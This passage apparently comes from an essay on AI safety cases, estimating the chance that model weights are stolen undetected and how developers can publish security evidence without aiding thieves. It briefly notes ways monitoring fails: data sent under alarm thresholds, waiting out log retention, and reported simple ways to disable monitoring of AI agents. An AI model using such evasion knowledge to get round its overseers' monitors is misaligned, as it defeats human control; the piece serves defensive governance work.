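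A number can also look more certain than it is. Barrett and colleagues asked language models to play a panel of experts and estimate how likely various defeaters were to hold. For "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed", the average was 69 per cent, with a spread of 5 points. The spread comes from running the same procedure ten times, so it measures the consistency of the models' estimates, not their accuracy. *Defeater Cards* adds that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. For example, a developer that needs the chance of theft to be below 1 per cent will be tempted to choose a d of 91.

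People can interpret the same verbal estimate of probability differently. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, American decision-makers did this with "fair chance" before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, which contributed to its failure. A developer that calls theft "unlikely" could mean a probability of 1.1 or 8.2 per cent. If R₂ is 100 times R₁, the possibility of theft doubles the risk at 1.1 per cent and multiplies it by nine at 8.2 per cent. Numerical estimates can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the Challenger disaster, before which engineers worried about the space shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the danger.

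The critics are right that these estimates shouldn't be trusted to the decimal place. If the prior for a leading state could be anywhere from 3 to 30 per cent, and d from 10 to 40 per cent, the chance of theft given silence is between 2 and 28 per cent. That range is too wide for certifying anything, but it still shows that a developer that relies on silence can't ignore theft by states unless it has evidence that R₂ is much less than 100 times R₁. At that ratio, even a 2 per cent chance of theft would nearly triple the risk.

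The calculation also shows where more evidence would help most. If d for states is 20 per cent, doubling it lowers the chance of theft only from 8.2 to 6.3 per cent. Halving the prior instead, by making theft harder, lowers the chance to 4 per cent. Finding out whether R₂ is 6 or 100 times R₁ changes the total more than either of these steps.

The people who choose the inputs should not all work for the developer. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer's own team builds the strongest case it can, and that challengers inside and outside the company then look for flaws in it. One of their exercises is to imagine that the safety case has failed and identify the most likely reason. Here, the team would imagine that someone has already stolen the weights and work out how. If the most likely route is one that no monitor covers, the team should lower d before anyone uses it in a calculation.

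### Publishing the evidence without helping thieves

Outsiders can challenge a detection probability only if they know how it was estimated, but the details they need would also help a thief. If a developer publishes how much data sets off an alarm, a thief can send slightly less, and if it publishes how long it keeps logs, a thief can wait until they are deleted.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten security controls in its August report without saying which six, so a reader can't tell whether the limits on outgoing data, for example, have an important exception. Anthropic also acknowledges in the report that there are simple ways to disable some of the monitoring of its AI agents, but describes them only in the unredacted version, partly to keep them out of search engines and training data. That is a sensible precaution, and mentioning that the weaknesses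 exist makes the public version more honest.

Weaknesses are more dangerous to publish than strengths, so if a developer redacts only what would help an attacker, the public version will make its security look better than it is. Independent reviewers can correct for this if they see everything. For its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic gave the redacted text to METR and to an internal team that challenges its safety claims, and asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

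For the no-theft premise, reviewers should also say whether the hidden evidence would raise or lower a reader's estimate. They could publish their own range for d against each class of adversary, with the number of exercises it is based on, the period the logs cover and the date of their review. A thief would learn little from a statement such as "between 10 and 40 per cent for leading states", because it doesn't reveal which routes are unwatched. Publishing the range might encourage some attackers, but a state able to steal the weights has probably made its own estimate. The unwatched routes, alarm thresholds and unrepaired flaws can stay in the version that only the reviewers read.
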